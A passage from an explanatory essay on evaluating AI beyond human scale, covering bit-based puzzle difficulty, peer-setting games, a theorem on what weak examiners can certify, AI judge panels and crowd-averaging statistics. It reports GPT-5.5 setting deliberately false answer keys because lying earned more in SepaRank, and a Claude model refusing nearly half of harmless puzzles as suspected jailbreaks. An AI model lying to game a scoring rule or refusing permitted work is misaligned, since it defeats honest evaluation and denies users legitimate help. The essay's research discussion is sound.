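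GPT-5.6-sol had the highest ability of the twelve. Its fitted success rate falls to one third at 190 bits, and the hardest certified item has 380, which leaves a window of about 190 bits in which the test could distinguish a stronger model. But the window contains only ten items. GPT-5.6-sol solved two of them on most of its attempts, and with so few items its true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 56%. Without the hardest item, the window would shrink to about 113 bits, because the second-hardest has 303.

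In one of the items at 303 bits, each term is a snooker ball and a number. The fourth term is "brown 71". Brown is the fourth ball in order of value and is worth 4 points. Multiplying 4 by the term's position in the sequence, also 4, gives 16, and squaring that gives 256. The digits of 256 add up to 13. Adding the position again gives 17, and reversing the digits gives 71. An even result would then be halved. All twelve models were given 60 such terms. Most continued the colours correctly, but none produced the right numbers.

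A model that found this rule might not be better at anything else. The rule is hard to find because it is long and arbitrary, whereas scientists look for rules that are simple once found.

Hernández-Orallo stresses that each extra bit doubles the computing needed for the search. That is true of blind search but is little guide to how models work. GPT-5.6-sol is 73 bits ahead of Claude Haiku 4.5, so by this rule it would search roughly 10²² times as much, which it plainly doesn't. The bit count ranks items by difficulty but doesn't measure how much more effort or insight an examinee needs.

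A much cruder measure, the number of characters in the rule as Gemini first wrote it, also predicts success quite well. Its rank correlation with success is −0.68, compared with −0.79 for the full measure. Leaving the logarithm of the number of steps out of the full measure only changes the correlation to −0.78. On the harder half of the items, where prediction matters most, bits do better than characters, with a correlation of −0.48 with the success of the six strongest models, compared with −0.31.

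Some failures did not reflect ability. Claude Fable 5.1 refused 100 of its 213 attempts, and Hernández-Orallo guesses that this was because the cryptic sequences resembled attempts to get round its safety rules. He therefore used a version that hands refused questions to another Anthropic model, so the score for Claude Fable 5.1 partly reflects that model's answers. Excluding the attempts that the Claude models still didn't answer does not change the −0.79.

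### How weak the examiner can be

C-test ONE still has a ceiling, because Qwen3-14B has to follow a rule before the item counts. For the snooker rule, Qwen3-14B needed the full description and 6,000 tokens to produce the right terms. Hernández-Orallo also tried the smaller Qwen3-8B, which certified only 32 items, none above 190 bits, and the correlation between difficulty and success fell to −0.53. On Qwen3-8B's scale, which assigns more bits to the same items, GPT-5.6-sol's success rate would drop to one third only at 283 bits, and Qwen3-8B couldn't certify items that hard.

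A weak examiner can therefore test a stronger examinee with puzzles much harder than the examiner can solve, as long as the rules behind them are not too long for the examiner to follow.

### Hard items with easy solutions

The bit count is an upper bound on difficulty. It is the lowest count among the descriptions anyone has tried, and an untried description may have a lower one. Checking every shorter description would take far too long.

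One item has 242 bits because the description Qwen3-14B needed lists the chess pieces and the colours of the rainbow. The strongest models know these lists and can recognise them from the visible terms. The six strongest answered the item correctly in 61% of attempts, compared with an average of 19% for items in that range.

Another item begins with the symbols of hydrogen, helium, lithium and beryllium, then skips boron. The rule starts with the numbers 1 and 3. At each step, it prints the symbol of the element with the smaller number, then doubles that number, subtracting 118 if the result is over 118. Qwen3-14B needed the complete algorithm and more than 10,000 tokens, which gave a difficulty of about 201 bits. But from the 37th term on, every block of eight elements appears twice. The examinees saw 60 terms, so they could get the next five by copying from the previous block.

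Claude Sonnet 5 got this item right all three times. GPT-5.6-sol worked out the doubling but missed the second number, and failed every time. The score doesn't show whether the Claude model found the rule, which would be impressive, or noticed the repetition, which a patient child could do.

The opposite error is also possible. A hash function scrambles text into a number that reveals nothing about the original. "Give the first digit of the hash of each whole number" is a short rule, so it takes few bits to describe, but nobody could infer it from the digits. No such item got into C-test ONE, because a language model without a calculator can't compute a hash to certify the item. An examiner with better tools would have to watch for such items. Hernández-Orallo suggests flagging any item whose rule is short but takes no fewer bits to describe when the terms are visible.

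### Questions that divide the others

C-test ONE is limited to sequences that follow a rule. *Measuring Intelligence Beyond Human Scale* (Han, Moschopoulos and colleagues, 2026) introduces SepaRank, a system meant to also cover questions whose answers nobody can check. It measures test-takers relative to one another, as Elo ratings do, and uses no judge.

In each round, every model takes one turn as the setter. The setter writes a yes-or-no question and commits to an answer, which becomes the answer key whether or not it is true. Five other models, the answerers, each state a probability p that the committed answer is yes. The setter earns four times the variance of these five probabilities, so it does best when some are close to 0 and others close to 1. Each answerer has a Brier loss of (p − y)², where y is 1 if the key is yes and 0 if it is no.

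The Brier score rewards answerers for reporting their true confidence. Suppose an answerer thinks the chance of yes is 70%. If it reports 70%, its expected loss is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. If it reports 100%, its expected loss is 0.3.

One question from the games was whether Windsor, in Canada, is farther south than Detroit (it is). The table shows one setter's turn, with invented probabilities.

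| Answerer | Stated chance of yes | Loss if the key is yes | Loss if the key is no |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 0.0025 | 0.9025 |
| B | 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| C | 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| D | 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| E | 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 |

The average is 55% and the variance is 0.122, so the setter earns 4 × 0.122, or about 0.49, whether it commits to yes or no. If it commits to yes, A does best and E does worst. If it commits to no, the order reverses, and A, which has the most geographical knowledge, comes last.

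After each round, the researchers convert each model's earnings as a setter and losses as an answerer to a common scale, then average the two. They rank the models by their totals over all rounds. Every five rounds, the system adjusts how it chooses answerers so that high-scoring models appear more often. Setters then gain more from questions that separate strong models from one another.

### Why private knowledge doesn't pay

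In a contest between two models, a setter could win by asking the other model to guess a number it has picked, or to factor the product of two huge primes. Neither question is useful for measuring intelligence, and both should score zero in SepaRank, because sensible answerers who can't know the answer all say 50%, so their answers have zero variance. One setter asked whether the 1,000th decimal digit of pi is odd, and GPT-5.4-nano correctly settled on 50%.

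This works only if the answerers are well calibrated. If four of them say 50% to the question about pi and an overconfident fifth says 95%, the setter earns 0.13. That score is partly deserved, because overconfidence is a weakness that raises the fifth model's expected loss. GPT-4o-mini, for example, was on the wrong side of 50% in 40% of cases but stayed confident. Its average loss was 0.388, while always saying 50% would have given it 0.25.

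Setters can also increase a small difference between answerers by combining questions. Suppose one answerer gives a 95% chance that a certain kind of statement is true and another gives 80%. If ten such statements are independent, the two should give about a 60% and an 11% chance that all ten are true. With just these two answerers, the setter's earnings would rise from 0.02 to 0.24. *How to measure intelligence beyond human scale*, a blog post about the paper, suggests that this may be a legitimate way to make a question harder.

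### The results, and the reward for lying

Han and colleagues ran ten games of 20 rounds with 11 models from five companies. They did this once with ordinary questions and once with questions about whether a short computer program would output 0 or 1. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 took the top two places in both versions, and GPT-4o-mini came last. The rank correlation between SepaRank scores and the models' average on existing benchmarks was 0.94. For individual benchmarks it ranged from 0.61 to 0.95, and it was 0.90 for Humanity's Last Exam. To save money, they ran the models on the lowest reasoning settings, and they warn that the margins of error are wide.

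With programs, the researchers could check the setter's answer by running the code. The answers were true 87% of the time, but setters earned 2.4 times as much from programs with false answers as from programs with true ones. The researchers think that some answerers worked out the output while others expected a lie, so the two groups disagreed.

According to a summary of *Measuring intelligence beyond human*, GPT-5.5, the winner, gave false answers 41% of the time. It reused one program about a Python quirk in different games, giving a true answer in one and a false answer in another. Each model set the same number of questions, so GPT-5.5 accounts for nearly 30% of all false answers. Part of the 2.4 may therefore reflect a strong model's skill at writing questions rather than the lies themselves.

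Claude Opus 4.8, by contrast, gave true answers 97.5% of the time and put explanatory comments in 92% of its programs, which helped the others solve them. It had the third-lowest loss as an answerer but came fifth overall. An employer might well prefer a model that explains its code, so a low score for setting questions doesn't necessarily mean low ability.

Setters can also create disagreement that has nothing to do with ability. The models played under invented names, and one setter asked whether the answerer's own name was Carol, Mallory, Bob, Heidi or Judy. If two of five answerers have a name on the list and all five answer truthfully, their probabilities are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. The setter then earns 0.96, the most any question can earn with five answerers.

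When answerers could see who had set each question and could reason at length, some models stopped answering the question and started predicting the setter. That takes some intelligence, but of the kind used to read an opponent in poker. GPT-5.5 worked out that one setter, Judy, chose whichever answer was true of Judy. Another setter kept asking whether the year was 2025 and committed to yes, then did the same with 2026, so Kimi K2.7 reported 100% for yes regardless of the date.

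Models also copied questions that had worked. The share of duplicates among the ordinary questions rose from 3% in the first five rounds to 20% in the last five.

### Puzzles that a computer can check

The obvious way to stop setters lying is to check their answers. *The Token Games* (Henniger and Poesia, 2026) takes this idea from sixteenth-century Italy, where mathematicians duelled by setting each other problems. Niccolò Tartaglia won a duel against Antonio Maria Fior because he had found a general method for solving cubic equations. Spectators could check his solutions without understanding the method.

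In the Token Games, each puzzle is a short computer program that returns "true" for a correct solution. A very easy one might accept any x for which x² = 1,522,756, and a solver could answer 1,234. The setter must submit its own solution. If the program rejects it, the opponent gets the point. If the program accepts it and the opponent also finds a solution, nobody scores. The setter wins the point only if its solution works and the opponent fails.

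Henniger and Poesia ran 918 duels of 14 rounds each between 18 models and converted the results into Elo ratings. The ratings had a rank correlation of 0.69 with Humanity's Last Exam, 0.77 with GPQA (a set of graduate-level science questions), and 0.84 with ARC-AGI (a set of abstract visual puzzles). The tournament cost about $2,400, a tiny fraction of the prize money for Humanity's Last Exam.

The setter's own solution was wrong in 28.2% of rounds, an error that might have earned it a bonus in SepaRank. The opponent solved the puzzle in another 55.6%. Henniger and Poesia conclude that creating good puzzles is substantially harder than solving them. The wrong solutions support this, but the rest of the gap between setting and solving partly follows from the rules, since a setter can win only when its opponent fails. If all the models became better solvers, they would all win fewer rounds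 as setters, even if their puzzles stayed as good.

A setter can still use private knowledge when its solution is checked. For example, it can encrypt a secret word and make the puzzle to recover that word, which is the same trick as multiplying two primes. Cryptography was the most common topic in GPT-5.5's puzzles, and 48% of GPT-5.4's involved hashing. Still, few puzzles seem to have been pure tricks. For 95% of the valid ones, either the opponent found a solution or the setter found one again without its notes. The remaining 5% came mostly from the strongest setters. Henniger and Poesia think these are genuinely difficult, but unsolvable tricks would have produced the same result.

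The Token Games also cover only questions that a program can mark. Han and colleagues wanted to include questions that a program can't mark, so they gave up checking, and this let in false answers.

### Beyond the range of the old tests

Support for all three tests comes partly from their agreement with benchmarks that people wrote. Researchers check a new test in the range where older tests work, then rely on it outside that range, where it may be useless.

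Even inside the range, a high correlation is weak evidence that a test ranks the strongest models correctly. If two tests rank 11 models identically except that one reverses the top three, their rank correlation is still 0.96, higher than SepaRank's 0.94. A high correlation is easy to get when the list includes both GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.5, because almost any sensible test will rank GPT-5.5 higher.

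The new tests disagree about the top models. The Token Games rate GPT-5.4 about 300 points above GPT-5.5, but SepaRank puts GPT-5.5 first. GPT-5.5 also scores higher on four of the five benchmarks that Henniger and Poesia used for comparison. The duels in The Token Games may have revealed a strength of GPT-5.4 that the benchmarks miss, or GPT-5.4 may just be good at writing puzzles about hashing. The old benchmarks can't settle this, because a new test is useful only if it shows something they don't.

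Research on AI models that grade one another has the same problem. In *Agents-as-Peers* (2026), 12 AI agents marked each other's answers. On a set of questions about common misconceptions, the marks they gave each other correlated at 0.90 with their true accuracy, while the marks they gave themselves correlated at only 0.54. These questions had known answers, though, and on open-ended tasks the agents might all agree and be wrong. *The Metanym Game* (2026) gives more weight to judges who agree with the other judges on matters of fact, but a misunderstanding that all the judges share then counts as the truth.

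C-test ONE is easier to validate than SepaRank, because its bit count yields predictions that can be tested without a human benchmark. If the scale is sound, future models should be able to solve most 200-bit items before most 300-bit items. If they solve the 300-bit items first, the extra bits probably reflect shortcuts that Qwen3-14B missed. Nobody can run the same check on SepaRank's questions, because their only measure of difficulty is the answers they received.

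None of the three studies tested any people. GPT-5.6-sol's ability is about 160 bits, but nobody knows what a good human puzzle-solver would score, so the window above 190 bits is beyond today's models but may be within human reach. Researchers could in principle add a human comparison to SepaRank by letting people play as both setters and answerers. A model that beat every human player over many games would then have scored above the human level without anyone having to know the right answers, although under the present rules it might have won by lying more successfully than the other players.

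## The echo test: a proof of what a grader cannot certify

C-test ONE and SepaRank try to get more out of a weak examiner by designing a better test. But Mahran (2026) proves in *What Lies Beyond Perception* that no test an examiner marks unaided can show that an examinee draws finer distinctions than the examiner does. This is the strongest formal version of the first argument because it doesn't need premise 3, that judging an answer takes as much ability as producing it. Mahran assumes only that someone who can't tell two things apart responds to both in the same way.

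The idea began with a short conversation in Mahran's *Perception Lie Paradox* (2012). One person says "Hello", a second person repeats it, and the first concludes that they understand each other. She would conclude the same if the word meant something different to each of them. Likewise, someone who saw tomatoes in the colour that other people call blue, but had learnt to call it "red", would never reveal the difference.

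### Six paint chips

Suppose there are six paint chips, numbered on the back from 1 (the lightest) to 6 (the darkest). Examiner A can't tell 1 from 2, 3 from 4 or 5 from 6, but she can tell any other two apart. In the echo test, she shows the examinee each chip in turn, and the examinee hands one back from an identical set. She accepts it if it looks the same to her as the chip she showed.

Carl sees only two groups, {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6}. Chips 2 and 3 look the same to him, so he hands back the same chip for both. But A accepts only 1 or 2 in return for 2, and only 3 or 4 for 3. No chip is on both lists, so Carl must fail on 2 or on 3. For example, he passes on 1 and 2 if he hands back a 2, but only on 3 if he hands back a 3. He also fails on at least one of 4, 5 and 6 for the same reason, so he passes on four chips at most.

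Fiona can tell all six chips apart. If she knows how A groups them, she can return chip 1 when given 1 or 2, chip 3 when given 3 or 4, and chip 5 when given 5 or 6, and pass every time. Paul, whose eyes are exactly as good as A's, could return the same chips. A can't tell Fiona from Paul, and neither could an onlooker with better eyes, because the two do the same thing. Fiona could also return the exact chip each time, but A wouldn't notice the difference.

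Mahran proves both results for any set of inputs. An examinee that misses a distinction the examiner draws must fail somewhere, while one that draws all the examiner's distinctions can pass everywhere, whether or not it draws more. A full pass therefore shows that the examinee draws at least the examiner's distinctions, but not whether it draws others. There are 203 ways to sort six chips into groups, and a full pass on A's test rules out 195 of them. The other eight remain because the examinee may or may not be able to tell apart the two chips in each of A's three pairs.

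A cleverer test wouldn't help A. If she marks it unaided, she has to accept the same answers for chip 1 as for chip 2, since she can't tell which one she showed. Paul sees well enough to pass any such test, so passing it can't show that somebody sees more than Paul. Mahran calls the echo test "complete" because no other test that A can mark certifies more about what an examinee can tell apart.

Most people who warn that tests give only lower bounds on AI abilities point to the examinee's performance, since the examiners may not have found the prompt that brings out the model's best work. Mahran's limit comes from the examiner, so helping A see better will raise the lower bound, but coaxing Fiona to try harder won't.

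A failure is harder to interpret than a pass. Fiona could fail on purpose, or because she has misjudged how A groups the chips. So A can infer that an examinee who failed has missed a distinction only if she assumes that the examinee was trying to pass and knew what A would accept. She doesn't have to assume this to interpret a pass.

### Examiners with different blind spots

Examiner B groups the chips differently, as {1}, {2, 3}, {4, 5} and {6}.

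| Chip | What A sees | What B sees |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | light | very light |
| 2 | light | fairly light |
| 3 | medium | fairly light |
| 4 | medium | fairly dark |
| 5 | dark | fairly dark |
| 6 | dark | very dark |

No two rows are the same, so between them A and B can tell all six chips apart, though neither can do so alone. Paul passes A's test but fails B's, because he can't tell 1 from 2. Someone with B's eyes fails A's test, because he can't tell 2 from 3. Anyone who passes both tests must see six different chips.

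A and B can establish this by comparing results, without meeting. Each has to take the other's word for distinctions she can't see herself. This deference does no harm, because both have already contributed their own judgement. As a group, the two examiners know something that neither could have found out alone.

A second examiner who draws the same distinctions as A would add nothing. Mahran shows that another examiner makes a group more discerning if and only if she separates at least one pair that nobody else in it does. In his example of marking maths, if one marker reads only the final answers, a second who does the same is redundant, however careful he is. A marker who reads only the reasoning adds a great deal, because she can tell a sound solution from a lucky one.

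The group keeps this advantage only if it pools what its members see. If A, her double and B vote on whether chips 1 and 2 are the same, the result is two to one that they are, and the group loses B's distinction. Mahran's rule instead treats two chips as different if any member can tell them apart.

That rule is safe for him because his examiners never see differences that aren't there, but real examiners sometimes do. If each of ten examiners independently raises a false alarm 5% of the time, at least one will do so in 40% of cases. A real panel therefore has to balance missed differences against false alarms, and most panels settle for a vote.

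Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested such a panel. Nine AI models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli counted a verdict as right if it matched the majority of 100 people. To find out how many independent votes the panel was worth, Kohli used the formula

n_eff = n/(1 + (n − 1)r),

where n is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. With r at 0.39, nine judges are worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise this above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. On a second set of sentences the panel did clearly worse than its best member, by 77.7% to 84.2%.

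All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. People may also disagree on some of these items, in which case "wrong" only means siding with a minority. But Kohli found that differences in difficulty explained only a small part of the panel's shortfall.

*SynthAVE* (2026), a study of AI labelling for online shops, gives a more encouraging result. Its 21 judge set-ups were worth only about 2.6 independent votes, yet the panel beat every member. Errors correlated at 0.53 between judges from the same model family and at 0.34 between judges from different families, so a new family adds more than a new prompt. This fits Mahran's criterion only loosely, because both studies measured shared mistakes and not shared groupings. The criterion also doesn't cover averages of numerical guesses, where errors in opposite directions cancel out.

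### Passing without understanding

A colour photocopier would pass both A's test and B's. Competence requires telling inputs apart, since somebody who can't distinguish two questions with different answers will get at least one wrong. But this ability is far from sufficient, as Mahran himself stresses.

For language models, the gap between the two is enormous. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for practically all possible settings of a standard model's parameters, two different prompts produce two different internal states. The paper also reports billions of comparisons on six models, with no exceptions. One of the models was GPT-2 Small, which can barely do arithmetic. If an internal state counts as what a model perceives, GPT-2 Small already distinguishes between all prompts, and nobody can do better. The theorem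 would then not help us identify weak models or tell strong ones apart.

It is more useful to describe an examiner by grouping together the answers to which she would give the same verdict. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured something close to this in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*. They had seven AI judges assess whether scientific claims went further than the evidence, before and after small edits to the claims. Human annotators decided which edits changed the correct verdict. When the researchers set the judges' thresholds so that verdicts stayed the same after about 94% of the edits that should not have changed them, the verdicts changed after only 32% of the edits that should have.

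All seven judges were better at detecting that a claim covered more cases ("in all basins" instead of "in this basin") than that it had become more confident ("improves" instead of "may improve"). A panel of these seven would share that weakness. Nikolaou and colleagues' result implies that the models almost certainly registered every edit internally, so they were limited by how they used the information.

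The theorem also leaves out how hard an answer is to find. Mahran assumes that an examinee can work out anything that depends only on what it perceives, so in his model anyone who can tell two 600-digit numbers apart can also factor them. He acknowledges that computing the answer is a further ability, which the model does not represent, but this is often the ability that examiners care about. An examiner who can multiply can confirm that somebody has factored a number she could never factor herself. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because the two may read digits equally well.

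This is also why harder questions can raise the ceiling of a maths test but not of an echo test. They demand more work from the examinee, which a maths score reflects, but they don't improve the examiner's ability to judge the answers.

### Testing every input

A pass guarantees the floor only if the examiner tries every input. That is easy with six chips, but a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁴⁰ different ten-word prompts. If an examinee confuses a single pair among a million inputs, and so fails on one of the two, a random sample of 1,000 inputs has a 0.1% chance of including the one it fails on. Mahran doesn't work out how many inputs an examiner would need to try in practice.

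The guarantee is also weaker if Carl picks chips at random, because he may pass the test on both chip 2 and chip 3 by luck. Mahran proves that the chance of this is at most one in four, or at most one in 1,024 if A shows Carl each of the two chips five times.

Real eyes also don't sort paint into separate groups. Someone may be unable to tell shade 1 from shade 2, or 2 from 3, and still see that 1 is lighter than 3. Separate groups can't represent this, because 2 would have to share a group with both 1 and 3 while 1 and 3 were in different groups. Mahran leaves open whether his results extend to perception that comes in degrees.

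### Examiners with tools

Mahran allows a researcher to count either a bare AI model or the model together with its tools as the examiner. The same choice exists for people. With a proof checker, a mathematician can tell a correct proof of 13 million lines from a copy with one false step, which they couldn't do alone. Two predictions of a storm's position on Friday may look equally good to a forecaster on Monday, but the forecaster can tell them apart once the actual position is recorded. The proof checker and the record work like examiner B, because adding either one to the person makes a sharper examiner that can make distinctions the person couldn't make alone.

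An experiment on AI judges shows how much such additions can matter. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) had three models look for errors in AI-written text, with and without the source the text was based on. They scored each judge by averaging the share of faulty items it caught and the share of sound items it did not flag, so guessing gives 0.5. The three judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source, and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. The most expensive judge cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest, but the best judge without the source scored far below the worst judge with it.

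In one case, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and an AI assistant replied that the passages it had found didn't answer the question. A judge given only this reply found nothing wrong with it in three attempts. The reply would have read the same if it had been true. When the judge was also given the passages, one of which gave a price range per square foot, it flagged the mistake.

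Extra information can also make a judge worse. Mahran's model allows for this, because changing a single AI judge's prompt can remove a distinction, although adding an examiner to a group never does. In a test by Kumar and colleagues, giving the judge a news article raised its precision, the share of its complaints that were justified. Adding a correct reference summary erased 82% of that gain. The judge still had the article but evidently used it badly.

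A related theorem in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) limits how much a judge can add to true answers when it is right no more often than the examinee. Suppose an examiner has the true answers to 500 randomly chosen questions and lets the judge mark a million more. The best unbiased way of combining the two is no more precise than having the true answers to 1,000 questions and no judge. The examiner can still measure an examinee who is more accurate than the judge, but the precision depends mainly on the number of true answers.

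When the true answers are unavailable and a judge's opinions serve as the answer key, the scores can rank examinees in reverse order of accuracy. Suppose a judge is right on 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions. Xavier is right on the same 80 and five more, and Yvonne is right on the same 80 and fifteen more. Graded against the judge's answers, Xavier scores 95, because he agrees with the judge on the 80 and also makes 15 of the same mistakes. Yvonne scores 85, and somebody who is always right scores 80. Dorner and colleagues prove that this reversal always happens on yes-or-no questions when every examinee is right wherever the judge is right.

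Their limit on what a judge is worth applies to tasks where judging is about as hard as doing, and they make an exception for tasks where judging is much easier. The limit therefore depends on premise 3. Mahran's theorem holds without that premise, but it covers only what an examinee can tell apart.

It is fair to object that no measurement could count against Mahran's theorem if every successful one is credited to a sharper examiner. But the first argument also assumes that human examiners cannot improve on their unaided judgement, which the proof does not establish.

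Mahran replies that somebody must also certify the sharper examiner, which takes a still sharper examiner, who needs certifying in turn. He concludes that those being supervised can't verify that their supervisor is adequate. This is a serious problem when the new examiner is another AI model and its verdicts are the only evidence anyone has. It is much less serious for a proof checker, whose rules people can inspect one at a time, or for a map of where a storm went.

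## Guessing the weight of an ox

Mahran's examiners A and B gain from working together because each sees differences that the other misses. A group that estimates a number can gain in another way, because overestimates and underestimates partly cancel out when averaged. With numbers, we can calculate exactly what happens to a group and its members when they all adopt the group's opinion, as in the second puzzle.

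The best-known example is a competition at a livestock show in Plymouth, where visitors paid sixpence to guess what an ox would weigh once slaughtered and "dressed". The statistician Francis Galton borrowed the tickets for *Vox Populi* (1907), threw out 13 that were defective or illegible, and ranked the other 787. He took the middle guess, or median, as the crowd's opinion, because a majority of entrants would have called any other figure too high or too low. The median was 1,207 lb, less than 1% above the ox's dressed weight of 1,198 lb.

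Both figures were slightly wrong. Wallis (2014), in *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, went through Galton's papers and found that the median was 1,208 lb and the organiser had reported a weight of 1,197 lb. Galton's draft has the right median, the wrong weight and the right difference of 11 lb. The draft's median and weight didn't differ by 11 lb, and whoever corrected the mismatch changed the median instead of the weight.

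Galton published the mean, 1,197 lb, only after a reader brought it up. It was exactly the ox's true weight. *Author Misreads Expert Re Crowds?*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, complains that because people know the story from James Surowiecki's book *The Wisdom of Crowds*, they now tell it as a success for the mean, which Galton never defended.

About a quarter of the guesses were below 1,162 lb and a quarter above 1,236 lb, and the standard deviation was 61.9 lb. If the guesses were independent and had no shared bias, the mean of 787 of them would typically miss the ox's weight by 61.9/√787, or 2.2 lb. A mean within a few pounds would therefore be expected, though matching the weight exactly took some luck.

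The median's success is also less surprising than it looks. *On the efficacy of the wisdom of crowds to forecast economic indicators* (2022) explains that a median always beats at least about half the guesses. If the median is too low, for example, every lower guess is further from the truth. Galton's table of percentiles suggests that about one entrant in nine beat the median. Galton had compared the entrants to ordinary voters, but Perry-Coste, who knew such competitions in Cornwall, suspected in *Not a Vox Populi, but a Vox Expertorum* (1907) that the great majority were butchers, farmers or others who worked with cattle.

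### What disagreement does to an average

Call the truth T, a member's guess x and the group's average m. Each member's error has two parts:

x − T = (x − m) + (m − T).

Now square both sides and average over all members. The cross term, 2(x − m)(m − T), averages to zero because guesses above and below m balance out. This leaves

average of (x − T)² = average of (x − m)² + (m − T)².

The average of (x − m)² is the group's prediction diversity, so

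squared error of the average = average squared error of members − prediction diversity.

The social scientist Scott Page calls this the diversity prediction theorem. Suppose the truth is 100 and three people guess 80, 100 and 132, for an average of 104.

| Guess | Error | Squared error | Distance from 104 | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | −20 | 400 | −24 | 576 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | −4 | 16 |
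| 132 | +32 | 1,024 | +28 | 784 |
| Average | +4 | 474.7 | 0 | 458.7 |

The group's squared error is 474.7 − 458.7 = 16, which is the square of its error of 4.

If all three members hear the average and adopt it, each one's squared error becomes 16, the diversity falls to zero, and the group no longer beats its members. Step 4 of the second argument, that the group's opinion is no better than any member's, is now true, but only because the members' average squared error fell from 474.7 to 16 while the group's stayed the same. Only the member who had guessed 100 became less accurate. The theorem guarantees only that the average guess does at least as well as the members do on average, so an individual member can still beat it.

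This worked because all three guessed before they heard the average. If the other two had copied the one who said 80, the group's squared error would have been 400.

More diversity makes a group more accurate only for a given level of individual error, so trying to disagree more won't necessarily help. Suppose each of the three members tosses a coin and adds 30 to their guess for heads or subtracts 30 for tails. On average, this raises the diversity by 600, but it raises the members' squared error by 900. The group's expected squared error therefore rises from 16 to 316. In a large group the added noise would mostly cancel out, but the group's guess would still be no better.

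Diversity also doesn't protect a group from a shared bias. If the three had guessed 180, 200 and 232, the diversity would still be 458.7, but the group's squared error would be 10,816. The theorem is true of any set of numbers, so it can't explain why Galton's crowd came so close. The usual explanation, which *Wisdom of crowds* (2020) discusses critically, is that people's errors are spread evenly around the truth.

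The guarantee also depends on how errors of different sizes are scored. Laan, Madirolas and de Polavieja (2017), in *Rescuing Collective Wisdom when the Average Group Opinion Is Wrong*, point out that under some scoring rules an average does worse than a randomly chosen member. For example, if a guess must be within 2 of the truth to win a prize, a random member of the trio has a one-in-three chance of winning, but their average of 104 doesn't win.

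### Seeing other people's guesses

In real groups, people usually hear some of the others' opinions before they settle on their own. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues tested how this affects estimates in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011). They put 144 students in Zurich into twelve groups of twelve. Each student sat in a cubicle and answered six questions, such as how many murders Switzerland registered in 2006, five times each. Between attempts, the students saw the group's average for two questions, everyone's guesses for another two, and nothing for the remaining two. They earned money for answers close to the truth, but not for agreeing with each other.

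Many students got the order of magnitude wrong, which makes an ordinary average very inaccurate. Switzerland had 184 inhabitants per square kilometre. The median first guess was 130, but the mean was 2,644. Over all six questions, the mean was closer to the truth than an individual's first guess in only 21% of cases. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because a few wild guesses also make the members' average squared error very large. Galton's median would have been much more accurate, and *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (2026) concludes that it performs better than averaging overall. Lorenz and colleagues used the logarithms of the guesses, which reduces the influence of very large numbers. On that scale, the group's average was closer than the individual's guess in 77% of cases.

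When students saw what others had guessed, their guesses became much more alike, but the group's error fell only slightly. The true answer also tended to end up nearer the edge of the group's range, and the students became more confident. Someone who consulted such a group would hear twelve similar answers and might trust them too much.

Farrell reanalysed the data, however, and found that the students' individual estimates had improved. This must happen if diversity falls and the group's error stays the same. Rauhut (2011), in *Reply to Farrell*, answered that such improvement can go together with "collective tunnel vision". Both points are fair, because the students gained by listening to one another, but an outsider could no longer tell from the spread of guesses how uncertain they were.

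*The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds* (Becker, Brackbill and Centola, 2017) reports a larger experiment, run online. Groups of 40 estimated quantities such as the calories in a meal or the number of sweets in a jar. Everyone guessed once alone and then revised twice. In 13 decentralised groups, each person saw the average guess of four others. In 13 centralised groups, one person at the hub saw the average guess of the other 39, who saw only the hub's guess. Eight control groups revised without seeing anyone else's guesses.

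The table shows how far each group's mean was from the truth, in standard deviations of people's first guesses.

| Groups | First guess | Third guess |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Decentralised | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Centralised, hub pulling the mean towards the truth | 0.56 | 0.32 |
| Centralised, hub pulling the mean away from the truth | 0.84 | 1.01 |

The mean guess became more accurate in 12 of the 13 decentralised groups, even though the spread of guesses fell from 0.96 to 0.55. The average individual's error fell from 0.99 to 0.76, compared with 1.00 to 0.97 in the control groups.

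If everyone moves the same fraction of the way towards the group's average, the average doesn't change. The average improved here because people whose first guesses were further from the truth revised more, even after allowing for how far they were from their neighbours. In the earlier example, suppose the person who guessed 100 keeps that guess while the other two move halfway to 104. The guesses are then 92, 100 and 118, and the group's squared error falls from 16 to about 11.

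A centralised group, by contrast, depends on its hub. A good hub would have been difficult to pick in advance, because people who did well on one kind of question were hardly more likely to do well on another (the correlations averaged 0.03 to 0.04).

The two studies probably reached different conclusions because they differed in size and in how they measured error. The shape of the network doesn't explain it, since the groups in Zurich were decentralised too, with everyone seeing the same information about everyone else. Becker and colleagues found that the error of the ordinary mean fell by about 11%, an effect that is easy to miss in groups of twelve. Lorenz and colleagues measured error on a logarithmic scale and did record a small improvement. They attributed it to the inflated averages that students saw, which raised guesses that were mostly too low. So the studies disagree mainly about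 whether a modest gain for the group is real. In both experiments people's guesses became more alike and individuals became more accurate, although for the Zurich data Farrell's reanalysis, not the original study, showed the individual gains.

Pilgrim and Becker (2024), in *Individuals, Crowds, and the Network Dynamics of Belief Accuracy*, show why individuals so often gain. Applying the diversity theorem before and after a discussion gives

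change in members' average squared error = change in the group's squared error + change in diversity.

If a discussion raises the trio's squared error as a group from 16 to 100 but cuts their diversity from 458.7 to 100, the group gets worse, yet its members' average squared error falls from 474.7 to 200. Diversity fell in 90% of 2,236 trials from six earlier papers. People who changed their guesses were usually more likely to improve than to get worse, even when their group got worse, except in centralised groups that got worse, where there was no clear effect either way.

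Even an expert should usually listen a little. If her errors are independent of the group's, Pilgrim and Becker's formula for the best weight on her own guess is

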